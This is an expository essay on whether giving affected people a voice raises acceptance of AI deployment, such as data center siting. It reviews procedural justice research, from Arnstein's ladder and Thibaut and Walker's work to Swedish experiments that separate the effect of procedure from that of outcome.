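# Does giving affected people a voice increase acceptance of AI deployment?

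## What acceptance means and how voice might change it

Companies, governments and advisory bodies often claim that people accept an AI system more readily when they have had a say in it. Giving people a say is usually called public participation, which can mean anything from an online survey to a binding vote. This prediction could be wrong even if participation is worth having for other reasons.

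For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organizations, including the OECD, UNESCO and Amnesty International. They sorted the benefits these organizations expected from involving users, affected people and other stakeholders. Sixteen of the 29 expected greater public understanding and trust. More of them wanted to shift decision power toward affected people (26), wanted developers to understand the setting in which a system would work (26), or hoped to foresee risks (22). The review left out guidance from private companies, so the counts do not cover what AI developers themselves promise.

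They also did not grade the evidence behind each expected benefit, and one of the documents offers little. In *Democratizing AI*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Gilman (2023) writes that participation adds legitimacy because people trust processes that they understand and influence, but she gives no source for this. The research she cites elsewhere comes mostly from environmental and anti-poverty policy. It includes a 2008 National Academies volume whose editors found that participation is associated "on average" with better results, including greater legitimacy. That is a reason to take her claim seriously, but an average association in environmental planning doesn't show what caused the better results or whether they carry over to AI. Gilman also warns that badly run participation can backfire.

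The claim now matters especially in two areas. One is the siting of data centers, the large halls of computers on which AI runs. The people affected live nearby and have some means of refusing. A council can withhold a permit, and some towns have held votes. The other is model behavior, meaning the rules a company trains an AI model to follow, such as how to handle a political argument. Those rules affect millions of people who have no local government in common, and the company chooses whether to consult any of them. Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, see promise in early exercises by Meta and Anthropic, and think that democratic processes could improve public trust in critical decisions. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, which the Social Science Research Council posted, warns that without public engagement, AI deployment and governance "will lack legitimacy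 and risk public backlash".

### Five terms

Such statements often use trust, legitimacy, acceptance and support interchangeably, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a school board plans to start lessons at 8:00 instead of 9:00 and holds a hearing for parents. Ana tells the board that the first bus cannot reach the school in time. She has had *voice*, the chance to state her views to those who decide, whether or not they affect the decision. The board then moves the start to 8:15 so that the bus can arrive in time. Now she has also had *influence*, the power to change the decision. Influence can range from changing a detail, as here, to a veto.

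Ana still thinks children should sleep longer, so she does not *support* the plan. Support means a favorable attitude to the decision itself. But she gets her son to school on time and signs no petition, which shows *acceptance*, a willingness to live with and comply with a decision whether or not one likes it. She also believes the board had the right to set the hours and did so properly, which is *perceived legitimacy*.

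Other parents combine these differently. Ben likes the early start but thinks the board acted improperly, because he has learned that it signed the new bus contract before the hearing. Carla agrees with Ben about the hearing and with Ana about sleep, and she complies because changing schools would cost too much. Judging acceptance by the absence of petitions would give all three parents the same score, though only Ana thinks the board acted properly.

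### Arnstein's ladder

Influence comes in degrees. The best-known scale of it, from Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969), ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the end product. Arnstein drew on US urban renewal and anti-poverty programs, one of which she had advised.

Arnstein put manipulation and therapy at the bottom of her ladder and counted neither as participation. In manipulation, officials seat residents on advisory committees to engineer their support, and in therapy they treat the residents as the problem to cure. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation. She called these tokenism because citizens may hear, be heard and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens cannot bargain over the decision until the sixth rung, partnership. They hold most of the votes on the seventh, delegated power,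 and run the program themselves on the eighth, citizen control.

One of Arnstein's examples shows that a recorded "yes" can be weak evidence of acceptance. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents of a neighborhood that was half black and half white met to discuss a plan for six small children's playgrounds, four in the white district and two in the black one. When several black representatives objected, a city official gave a long technical explanation of land costs that most of the residents plainly did not understand. The group endorsed the plan, although federal observers thought the city could have afforded a fairer split. The residents had a voice, but Arnstein attributed their formal acceptance to jargon, the official's prestige and a sense of futility.

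Arnstein meant her ladder of citizen participation to be provocative, and she acknowledged that describing real cases might take 150 rungs. The ladder ranks participation only by how much power people have. It doesn't show that people on higher rungs accept decisions more readily, and people with a veto may well use it to block a decision.

Where researchers have looked, most participation in commercial AI would sit low on the ladder. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, found that commercial AI labs took a piecemeal approach to participation and gave participants no decision-making power. Two years later, Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 AI practitioners, most of them in Europe. The most common ways of involving outsiders were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which usually come after a company has fixed a system's purpose and main features. None of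 the ten practitioners they interviewed had set a system's objectives together with its users or other people it would affect.

### Three possibilities

When people accept a project after a company consults them, they may do so because they were heard, even if the decision didn't change. This would be an example of what psychologists call the fair process effect, in which people who judge a procedure fair react better to its result, even a bad one. If this explanation is right, acceptance should rise even among those who wanted the opposite decision, and it should rise most among people who spoke or knew that others had spoken. It also depends on their believing that someone listened. Using a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson found that politicians who listened and explained themselves won more acceptance than politicians who simply followed majority opinion. But people on the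 losing side struggled to believe that the politicians had been responsive at all.

Alternatively, voice may increase acceptance through its influence on the project. For example, neighbors tell a developer that a data center's cooling fans will keep them awake, the developer moves the fans, and people accept the data center because it is quieter. If voice works this way, acceptance should depend on what changed. Neighbors who never came to a meeting should also become more accepting, since they get the same quiet nights, and a hearing that changes nothing should not increase acceptance.

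Sometimes the better decision is not to deploy a system. Gilman describes tenants in Brooklyn who learned in 2019 that their landlord planned to replace their keys with facial recognition. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. Gilman suggests that asking the tenants first might have resolved the dispute without lawyers. That may be true, but she gives no reason to think that asking would have led to the system being installed. She also notes that US environmental reviews, which require public input, sometimes lead agencies to abandon projects that the public is likely to dislike. A company that consults people to win approval presumably does not want that outcome.

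The remaining possibility, which worried Arnstein, is that the decision is already settled and the consultation lets powerholders "claim that all sides were considered". She cites a meeting of about 300 residents in New Haven, Connecticut, where members of a parents' association demanded to know why residents had had no part in drafting a grant proposal. The official in charge replied that the meeting was an example of participation in planning, and called for a show of hands on each component. If voice works only in this way, the plan should not change after the consultation, and the organizer should cite the consultation to regulators or the press. Acceptance among the people affected should stay flat, or may even fall once they see that they could not have changed the decision, a reaction that researchers call the frustration effect. People who know only that a consultation took place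 could well be more impressed by it than those who attended.

The decision stays the same in both this last case and the first, so comparing the plan before and after cannot tell them apart. The difference is whether the affected people become more willing to live with the decision. In an awkward case between the two, people accept a decision because they wrongly think their views could have changed it. Their acceptance is real while that belief lasts, so a researcher who surveys them at the end of the meeting will count it as a success for voice.

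### Why the outcome has to stay fixed

Suppose one school district holds a hearing and moves its start time from 8:00 to 8:15, and 70% of parents accept the new hours. A second district holds no hearing and keeps its 8:00 start, which 45% of parents accept. The hearing may not explain the whole 25-point gap, because parents in the first district also got fifteen more minutes of sleep.

A third district that held a hearing but still chose 8:00 can separate the effect of the hearing from that of the later start. If 50% of parents accept the decision there, the hearing accounts for 5 of the 25 points and the later start for the other 20. If 65% accept it, the shares reverse. So a test of whether voice alone increases acceptance has to hold the outcome fixed while varying the *procedure*, meaning how the decision was actually made. The researcher should also assign the procedure at random, because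 boards that choose to hold hearings may already have friendlier parents and, as Gilman points out, people who attend hearings tend to have more money and free time than those who do not.

Asking people how fair they found a procedure is a poor way to measure its effect on acceptance. Their answers measure *perceived fairness*, and a parent who got the hours she wanted may rate the meeting that set them as fairer. A strong link between perceived fairness and acceptance could then come largely from *outcome favorability*, how closely the decision matches what a person wanted. This matters for procedural fairness theory, which holds that the way authorities make decisions strongly affects people's willingness to accept them. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) disputes that claim.

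An experiment that fixes the outcome leaves participants no influence, so it cannot show what happens when people's objections improve a decision. To study that, researchers have to follow real disputes, find out what the developer or the government changed, and accept a less certain answer about causes.

### Reasons that do not depend on acceptance

Increasing acceptance is only one reason to give affected people a voice. *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?* (Kiss, 2014) summarizes three arguments that Fiorino made in 1990 for involving the public in decisions about environmental risk. The *normative* argument is that leaving decisions to technical experts is incompatible with democratic ideals, so people are owed a part in them. The *substantive* argument is that lay people's judgments about risk are as sound as those of experts, and sometimes sounder, because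 lay people notice problems that specialists miss. The *instrumental* argument is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. The claim that voice increases acceptance belongs to the instrumental argument, so evidence against it would not weaken the other two.

Advocates tend to present the three arguments together. The National Academies, for example, credit deliberation with serving all three purposes and also building acceptance. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues, in *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*, think the arguments can conflict, because each leads to a different process. An organizer with normative reasons invites everyone who has a stake and opens every stage and issue to them. One with substantive reasons invites people who know something useful and lets what they say change the goals of the policy.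 One with instrumental reasons invites those who could block the project or whose help it needs, and opens only the details to discussion.

Wesselink and colleagues interviewed 43 environmental professionals in eleven European countries and found that instrumental reasons dominated, along with a fourth kind they call legalistic, which means holding a consultation only because the rules require one. The AI practitioners surveyed by Kallina and colleagues had mainly commercial motives. More than half wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, 28% wanted to meet legal requirements, and 14% hoped to increase public trust. Only 4% had involved the general public, though 28% said their system affected it.

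An organizer's reasons for consulting people limit what the consultation can achieve. A developer who only wants a data center approved smoothly has reason to ask neighbors about the fence and the trees and to keep the building's location and size off the agenda. The developer may then never learn that the neighbors would have accepted the same building two miles further out.

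## Laboratory experiments on being heard

A developer who lets neighbors discuss a data center's fence but not its location lets them speak but not decide. In the 1970s, researchers began studying how people react to such arrangements, starting with courts. As MacCoun explains in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), a review of three decades of this research, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker divided a disputant's power into *process control*, which is power over the evidence and arguments the decider hears, and *decision control*, which is power over the result. Process control is a strong form of voice, because disputants control how their own case is presented. Decision control is a strong form of influence, and firms that let customers vote give them some of it.

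| Procedure | Who controls the presentation of the case | Who controls the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties and the mediator | The parties |
| Adversarial trial | The parties | A third party |
| Inquisitorial hearing | A third party | A third party |

A public hearing on a building permit comes closest to the trial, since residents make their case and the council decides.

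Thibaut and Walker described several ways of settling imaginary disputes to American students. They left out words such as "judge" and "lawyer" so that the students wouldn't just pick the system they knew. A strong majority called the adversarial procedure the fairest, even though it leaves the decision to someone else. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, while people in Asian countries were split between adversarial hearings and mediation. Apparently many people will hand over a decision if they can still make their case.

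Thibaut and Walker argued that people value making their case because it improves their chance of winning. If that were the only reason, people would not value a chance to speak after the decision is final.

### Ten schedules

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested the effect of being heard in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 students a simulated job drawing up schedules. Every student ended up with a goal of 10 schedules, but an experimenter set it differently in three randomly assigned groups.

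In the first group, the experimenter proposed a tentative goal of 12 schedules and asked the students what they thought. After hearing them, he lowered the goal to 10. In the second, he announced a final goal of 10 but said he would welcome their comments. He listened and then repeated the goal in "a calm and reassuring tone". Students in the third group learned that the goal was 10 and had no chance to comment.

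| Average rating | Voice before the decision | Voice after the decision | No voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3.70 | 3.15 | 2.43 |
| Perceived control | 3.26 | 2.52 | 1.68 |
| Acceptance of the goal | 5.93 | 5.67 | 4.33 |

Letting students speak raised their acceptance almost as much when they knew it was too late to make a difference as when their input seemed to make a difference. Compared with students who had no voice, those who spoke too late scored 1.34 points higher on acceptance, and those who spoke in time scored 1.60 points higher. Speaking too late therefore produced 84% of the acceptance gain from speaking in time, but only 57% of the gain in perceived fairness.

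The first group's ratings are hard to interpret, because those students watched the goal fall from 12 to 10. They had reason to think they had persuaded the experimenter, and 10 schedules may seem light to someone who was expecting 12. Comparing the other two groups avoids both problems, because they had the same final goal and were told of no other. Only one of them could comment on the goal. This is close to the test that the school districts in the earlier example would need, and here being heard raised acceptance of an unchanged decision.

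Students who spoke after the decision knew that it was final, yet they felt more in control than students who did not speak at all. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, mention earlier research in which people who spoke after a decision often thought their comments might still affect the result. Some of the acceptance among the students who spoke after the decision may therefore have come from the same mistaken belief. Probably not all of it did, since these students showed only about half the gain in perceived control but most of the gain in acceptance.

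The stakes were also low. The goal of 10 schedules lasted for one session, so a student who disliked it could forget about it by the evening, while a neighbor who dislikes the hum of a data center has to keep hearing it.

### Hope or respect

In Thibaut and Walker's account, usually called *instrumental*, people value voice as a means to a better result. Ana, for example, values the school board's hearing because the board might move the start time. Allan Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler proposed a *relational* account, in which people watch how authorities treat them for signs of where they stand in the group. They do this because they depend on groups and the people who run them, which exposes them to neglect and exploitation. They want to know whether the authority is neutral, can be trusted, and respects them as members. On this account, Ana values the hearing because a board that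 listens to her shows that she counts.

The instrumental account predicts that voice makes people more hopeful. Hildreth and colleagues noticed that no one had tested this directly, so they ran a contest that not everyone could win. In their first experiment, 129 students had five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box, and the experimenter told them that the more creative half would each win $5. Some students then explained in writing why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenter told the others that he or she would skip this usual step, and they wrote about their hometowns instead. Before hearing the results, all the students estimated their chances of winning and rated the fairness of the contest.

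Students who had argued for their ideas were clearly more confident of winning than those who had not. Voice could not have improved their chances overall, because everyone in a session either had this opportunity or lacked it, and half would lose either way. Students who had argued also rated the contest as fairer, by 6.88 to 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Their confidence didn't explain this difference, since the correlation between confidence and perceived fairness was only 0.035, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

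A second experiment, with 355 people, added a questionnaire on whether they felt respected and valued. It also added a group that wrote about their hometowns and never heard that anyone could explain their ideas. Perceived fairness correlated strongly with feeling respected (0.67) but only weakly with confidence in winning (0.12). Hildreth and colleagues found that feeling respected explained part of the difference in fairness ratings between people who had voice and people whom the experimenter had openly refused it. It did not explain the difference between people who had voice and those who had never heard of the opportunity. Some of the loss in perceived fairness may therefore come from noticing a refusal, rather than from simply having no voice.

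This favors the relational account, but less firmly than the correlations suggest. Hildreth and colleagues randomly assigned voice but could only measure respect, and people who think a contest is fair may well report that its organizer respects them. Participants rated fairness and respect in the same sitting, so their answers can't show which feeling came first.

In the second experiment, winning affected ratings about twice as much as having a voice. Winners rated the session and the experimenter 0.66 points higher than losers did, while people with voice gave ratings about 0.3 points higher than people without it. The experimenters had announced winners at random without judging anyone's ideas, so the winners were no more creative than the losers. The ratings measured how much people liked the experience, and nobody asked the losers whether they would accept the result.

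The benefit of voice showed up mainly among losers, although the difference between winners and losers could have been due to chance. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) found stronger evidence of the same pattern across 45 independent samples, including employees facing layoffs, pay freezes and drug tests. Fair procedures usually mattered most when the outcome was bad, and outcomes mattered most when the procedure was unfair. In one experiment, underpaid participants stole the most when the experimenter had also treated them unfairly. The review gives no average effect size because the studies measured reactions as different as theft and loyalty to an employer.

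In an experiment on court rulings, Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that participants who had gone through a fair procedure trusted judges more, and were less inclined to protest against the ruling, than participants who had gone through an unfair one. The effect on trust was weaker among those who attributed their outcome to external causes.

If the relational account is right, the effect of being heard depends on who is listening. MacCoun describes two studies, one of American workers and supervisors and one of English teachers in Japan, in which fair treatment mattered more in conflicts within a group, while getting what they wanted mattered more to people in conflicts between groups. Union members of various ethnic backgrounds were generally more willing to accept supervisors' decisions when procedures were fair, except those who identified strongly with their minority group and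 weakly with American society. A town council can tell residents that they are valued members of the town, which may matter to some of them. An AI company from another state can't offer that membership, so listening alone would probably gain it less acceptance.

Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos later suggested that people use the procedure as a clue to whether a decision is good when they lack better information. They may reason that a fair decision-maker probably made a fair decision. In the experiments Lind and van den Bos ran with colleagues, voice had less effect when people already knew whether to trust the authority, knew what others had received, or learned the result before learning about the procedure. MacCoun thinks such conditions are probably the exception in real life, but they seem common in local disputes over building projects. Neighbors often learn about a project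 before they learn about the hearing, and some already have a firm opinion of the developer.

### Evidence from real lawsuits

Researchers also studied people with money at stake, who had more to lose than students in a laboratory. In the 1980s, New Jersey began sending smaller car-accident lawsuits to *arbitration*, an informal hearing in which a neutral person proposes an award. The parties could reject the award and go to trial. Cases took longer, although officials had expected to save court time. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because many litigants now wanted the hearing. When asked why, they most often said they wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning or saving money.

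MacCoun, who worked on the evaluation, concludes that people were choosing procedures they valued. That seems right but incomplete. The hearings also let people have their say more quickly and cheaply than a trial would, and wanting a hearing is different from accepting its outcome.

A later study, *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik and colleagues, 1993), did measure acceptance. It followed people and companies whose federal lawsuits went to compulsory arbitration. As in New Jersey, either side could reject the award and demand a trial. MacCoun reports that litigants' views of how fair the procedure was predicted whether they accepted the award more strongly than the size of the award did. The path coefficients, which put different factors on a common scale, were 0.47 for fairness and 0.20 for size.

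This is some of the best evidence that fairness matters outside the laboratory. The litigants had lawyers, real claims and the power to refuse the award, so accepting it was a decision with consequences rather than a questionnaire answer. The result also held for companies, which might be expected to care only about the money. Perceived fairness predicted acceptance better than litigants' opinions of the award did.

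But 0.47 is the weight of *perceived* fairness, which partly reflects how favorable the outcome was. Lind and colleagues found that fairness judgments mediated much or all of the effect of litigants' opinions of the award. All of these litigants also went through arbitration, so there was no group without a hearing to compare them with.

What people say they accept can also differ from what they do. Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with legal authorities. Trust in the authority (0.46) and fair treatment (0.32) predicted acceptance of the result much better than the fairness of the result did (0.09). When they measured compliance directly, all three links were weak (0.12, 0.06 and 0.07). Tyler and Huo point out that fear of punishment can also make people comply, which is plausible. A company therefore cannot infer from good survey results that people will do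 what it asks.

People who do not accept a decision may sue, so lawsuits are another behavior to consider. Lind and three colleagues interviewed 996 workers who had lost their jobs. How employers treated them during the dismissal predicted whether they filed a claim better than the money they could expect to win did. Most of the workers presumably could not have kept their jobs by objecting. But the treatment that mattered was honesty and respect, which an employer can show without asking anyone's opinion, so the finding supports the relational account more than it supports voice.

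### When voice makes things worse

The psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues described the frustration effect, in which having a voice makes people more discontented. Folger's later theory of resentment helps explain when this should happen. He argued that people are most discontented when they can easily imagine a better result and see little justification for the one they got. A hearing can produce both conditions. A resident who spends an evening explaining why a data center should stand two miles further out has a better result clearly in mind. If the council then approves the original site without answering her, she has no reason to think the decision was right.

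In 1979 Folger and three colleagues studied voice together with peers' opinions of a result, and found that those opinions also influenced how fair the result seemed. Someone who leaves a hearing feeling fairly treated may change her mind when her neighbors tell her the result was unfair.

The most important condition is probably a sign that the decision-maker never meant to listen. Ben might have remembered the school board's hearing as fair if he had never learned about the bus contract.

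The experimenter told the students with ten schedules beforehand that their comments would change nothing. This made the exercise useless as consultation, but it was honest, so the students could not later discover that they had been misled. If a company promises to consider people's views when it has already signed a contract, it may lose any acceptance it gains once people find out.

Researchers long assumed that frustration effects were rare, and they may be rare in laboratories. Participants usually arrive alone, meet the experimenter once and go home before they can talk to each other about the experience. They also tend to face decisions about their own work or prize rather than policies that affect many people. The conditions for frustration are much easier to meet in a town where opponents hold meetings and request public records.

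Hildreth and colleagues give another reason for caution. If voice raises people's hopes of winning, an organization that offers it only as a gesture may leave them more disappointed when they lose. In their contest, however, losers with voice still reacted better than losers without it. The losers missed only a chance at a gift certificate, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react when they expected to stop a building next to their homes and failed.

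Strong moral convictions also limit the fair process effect. The psychologist Linda Skitka and a colleague told participants about a criminal trial. When the defendant's guilt was unclear, a fair trial made the verdict seem fairer. When participants had independent evidence that he was innocent, they judged a guilty verdict unfair even when the trial was fair. MacCoun is not sure how far this extends, because people in lawsuits also feel strongly about the right verdict and still care about procedure. Still, a company can't count on a good hearing to win over someone who thinks its product is wrong in itself.

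### A cheap way to get consent

If people accept a decision more readily after speaking to someone who won't change it, decision-makers may be tempted to hear people out with no intention of changing anything. Ronald Cohen warned in 1985 that employers, whose interests conflict with those of their employees, could use limited participation as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". Workers would feel better about their firm without any change in their pay or hours.

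MacCoun shares the worry and adds two cases. At a settlement conference that one of his collaborators attended, a lawyer said his client might refuse the deal because she "wants her day in court". The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement. In the other case, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a fellow researcher how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, hoping that fewer clients would contest their claims.

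The courtroom case is troubling because the judge may have used the woman's wish to be heard to get her to accept less than she deserved. MacCoun doesn't say whether the settlement was poor, and if it was fair, the judge gave her something she wanted without making her worse off. Her satisfaction would look the same either way, so satisfaction alone cannot show that a procedure has served people well.

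Critics have compared this to "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that institutions keep workers from seeing how the system really treats them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley saw a version of this danger in their own results, because their students felt fairly treated even though they knew the goal was final. The researchers reasoned that a decision-maker who hides the fact that comments cannot change the decision should find it even easier to make an unfair procedure seem fair.

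Defenders of the research point out that Tyler and Kathleen McGraw raised the problem themselves in a 1986 article, which argued that people learn to focus on opportunities to speak rather than on actual control over decisions. Tyler also says that his work describes when people defer to authorities, not whether they should. This is a fair defense of the research, but it doesn't stop an insurance executive from using the findings.

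A more substantial reply is that people really do want respect, and giving it to them does them no wrong. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one most likely to get them a good result. After the decision, they judged procedures by how well the authorities had treated them. Tyler and his colleagues trust the later judgment because it comes from experience, and think the earlier one reflects a common myth that people care mainly about their own interests. MacCoun is less sure, because people who can no longer change a result have a motive to make peace with it, and praising their treatment is one way to do so.

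MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. After a hearing, a researcher could ask residents whether they accept the decision and what they think their comments can still change, then check their answers to the second question against what the council has already signed. She could then tell them the truth and ask again whether they accept the decision. It would be hard to argue that residents who still accepted it had been manipulated. If most of them changed their minds, their earlier acceptance would have depended on being misled.

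## Swedish experiments on procedure against outcome

The woman who told her story in an empty courtroom was settling her own case, and most research on procedural fairness concerns decisions like hers, in which an authority deals with one person. A decision about a data center, by contrast, binds everyone who lives nearby, whether they spoke at the hearing, stayed at home or welcomed the project. A council cannot tailor that decision to each household the way a judge can adjust an award to suit one litigant. A resident who missed the hearing also learns little from it about how the council regards her.

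Allan Lind, who had helped to develop the relational account, later found that procedural fairness mattered less in decisions that affect a whole group. In the three studies reported in *Realpolitik versus fair process* (Leung, Tong and Lind, 2007), people's endorsement of such decisions depended more on how good the decision was for their group than on how fair they thought the procedure was, which reverses the usual finding for individual decisions. Among people who identified more strongly with the group, fairness mattered even less and the group's outcome even more.

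But a government can choose only who decides and how, not how fair people will think it is. In 2009, Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found that only 52 had varied the procedure itself, and only three of those had measured whether people accepted the decision. So they ran 27 experiments, and later a larger one to check the results.

### Four links

Suppose a town has to decide whether to ban religious symbols, such as veils and crucifixes, from its schools. It can leave the decision to expert administrators or hold a referendum. Esaiasson and colleagues traced the effects of procedure and outcome through four links.

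| Link | From | To | Size in one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Procedure (referendum instead of experts) | Perceived fairness | 0.285 |
| B | Perceived fairness | Acceptance | 0.378 |
| C | Favorable outcome | Perceived fairness | 0.196 |
| D | Favorable outcome | Acceptance | 0.323 |

The effect sizes come from 312 adults recruited among train and bus travelers in Gothenburg. Participants first stated whether they wanted such a ban in their own municipality. They then read a story in which either the citizens or the experts had decided to ban or to allow the symbols. The researchers randomly assigned both who decided and what they decided. Participants then rated how fair the decision process was and how willing they were "to accept and comply with" the decision. All answers run from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.1 is a tenth of the scale.

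In this model the procedure affects acceptance only by changing how fair people think it was. Its effect is therefore A multiplied by B:

A × B = 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108

A favorable outcome works in two ways. It makes people more accepting directly, and it makes the procedure look fairer, which adds to their acceptance:

D + C × B = 0.323 + 0.196 × 0.378 = 0.397

The researchers also estimated the procedure's direct effect, separate from its effect through perceived fairness. This was close to zero (−0.011) and brings the procedure's total effect to 0.097. Getting the preferred decision therefore mattered about four times as much as having a referendum. On the original seven-point question, the preferred decision made a difference of roughly 2.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the referendum.

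The referendum moved perceived fairness by less than a third of the scale, so its effect on acceptance through perceived fairness was less than a third of link B. A researcher who measured only link B would have missed this. She would have found that people who thought the procedure fair were much more willing to accept the decision, though some of them thought it fair because they had won, and she might have advised the town to hold a referendum.

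B may also be too large if, as MacCoun suspected, people who have accepted a decision then praise the procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues admit that a one-way link from perceived fairness to acceptance is probably an oversimplification. This is a problem for studies that rely only on B, such as the one of arbitration in federal lawsuits, but not for the estimate of the procedure's total effect, which rests on random assignment.

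### Referendums, experts and school classes

Fifteen of the 27 experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or elected representatives. According to the article, the outcome's total effect was consistently about twice that of the procedure, but the gap is wider in its published coefficients. In these fifteen experiments, a favorable outcome raised acceptance by 0.34 on average and a direct vote raised it by 0.06. The ratio was close to two to one in only two of them. The direct vote had a statistically significant total effect in six of the fifteen, while the outcome had a significant effect in all 27 experiments.

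These comparisons should have favored procedure, because a vote gives people influence as well as voice, and Esaiasson and colleagues think a referendum is probably the best procedure a government can use to win acceptance. It rarely made any difference whether experts or elected representatives decided.

A favorable outcome made the procedure look fairer in 25 of the 27 experiments. This effect was often at least as large as that of the procedure itself. People who read about the same referendum or committee judged it fairer if they liked its decision.

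Nine of the experiments used real decisions. The researchers gave each school class an average of about $290 to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a joint celebration. Students stated their preference, usually after about twenty minutes of discussion, and then the class decided by a procedure the researchers had assigned at random.

One of these experiments tested voice without influence. Experts made the decision, and only some classes could discuss the choice beforehand. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015, indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, the students in the experiment with ten schedules became much more accepting after commenting on a goal that was already final. But with only 118 students in a handful of classes, the experiment on discussion could have missed a real gain in acceptance of up to about 0.1. In classes that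 decided by a vote, discussing the choice first did not make the procedure seem fairer, presumably because students already had a say.

Cheating by the experimenters had a clearer effect. In some classes they took the side that had lost the vote and made everyone vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 lower in those classes than in classes where the experimenters stayed neutral.

| What the researchers varied | People | Total effect of procedure | Total effect of favorable outcome |
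|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts (religious symbols) | 312 adults | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Discussion before experts decide (class money) | 118 students | 0.015 | 0.177 |
| Discussion before a vote (class money) | 96 students | 0.014 | 0.364 |
| Neutral instead of biased vote (class money) | 210 students | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Referendum instead of local council (begging) | 1,001 adults | 0.024 | 0.416 |

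Only two of these procedures, the referendum on religious symbols and the neutral vote, had a statistically significant total effect. An organizer would apparently gain more by not rigging a decision than by adding a discussion to it.

To check the earlier results, Esaiasson and colleagues asked a random sample of adults from across Sweden about a local ban on begging, then a major controversy there (last row). Respondents again saw a referendum as fairer than a council decision, but it did not make them significantly more willing to accept the result. With differently worded questions, the effect of the procedure fell to 0.004, while the effect of the outcome was 0.377.

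All these figures describe how one person reacts, but an outcome's effect on a whole town also depends on how residents are divided. Suppose 60% want religious symbols out of schools and 40% don't. Switching from no ban to a ban raises acceptance by 0.397 among the 60% and lowers it by as much among the 40%, so the average rises by only 0.397 × 0.2, or about 0.08. The referendum's 0.097 applies to both camps, so it would raise the average slightly more. An authority can get the outcome's full effect only by finding a change that opponents want and supporters don't mind, such as quieter fans on a data center. The Swedish experiments tested only yes-or-no decisions, so they don't show how people react to such a concession.

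### People on the losing side

Authorities mostly need acceptance from people who did not get what they wanted. If Brockner and Wiesenfeld are right that fair procedures matter most to those people, an average over winners and losers understates the effect on the losers. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for this interaction between procedure and outcome in their data and found none.

The difference between individual and collective decisions may explain some of this disagreement, but probably not all of it, because Brockner and Wiesenfeld also covered decisions that bound many people. In one study, a financial company banned smoking at work and varied how much information and sensitivity it showed when explaining the ban to its 732 clerical employees. The information and the sensitivity both made the most difference to the heaviest smokers, who had the most to lose. The company gave employees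 reasons and showed concern, but it didn't give them a say in the ban. The Swedish experiments varied who decided and by what rules, but never the reasons given or the concern shown, so they may have left out the part of a fair procedure that losers value most.

The interaction is also less consistent than the review's 45 samples suggest. In a footnote, Brockner and Wiesenfeld give eight examples of studies that did not find it, or found the opposite on some measure, although a few of these partly fit the pattern.

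In the Swedish model, the moral convictions that Linda Skitka studied would make link D so large that B hardly matters. Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler have disputed her theory, but even if it is correct, the outcome can dominate without moral conviction. Noisy cell phones are presumably not a moral issue for most teenagers, yet when Swedish students read about teachers' right to seize them, a favorable outcome raised acceptance by 0.40 and 0.47 in two experiments, compared with 0.34 in both matching experiments on religious symbols.

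### Experiments that found more for procedure

Other researchers have found that procedure has larger effects, but mostly when they asked a different question. In *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, Magalhães and Abril used the Swedish design in a survey of 939 people before Portugal's 2017 local elections. Respondents imagined a mayor who had to choose between restoring run-down historic buildings and making municipal buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility, either after a public meeting where citizens could speak or in a closed session. Letting citizens speak had about twice the total effect of a favorable outcome (0.42 against 0.20).

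However, these numbers measure satisfaction with the mayor, and someone can be satisfied with a mayor while resisting her decision. The losers also lost very little, since hardly anyone feels wronged by a wheelchair ramp. Magalhães and Abril restrict their conclusion to choices in which both outcomes are good for society.

A South Korean experiment used more divisive decisions. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, asked 2,083 adults about spending more on a public park and about merging local schools. Some respondents read that the local government had consulted a citizen forum, and others that it had decided without public participation. The forum made the process seem more legitimate, fair and appropriate to both supporters and opponents of each policy. For the school merger, the effect was larger among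 opponents, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld would predict, but for the park it was larger among supporters. Kim and colleagues did not measure acceptance because they doubted that an imagined case could show whether people would really comply.

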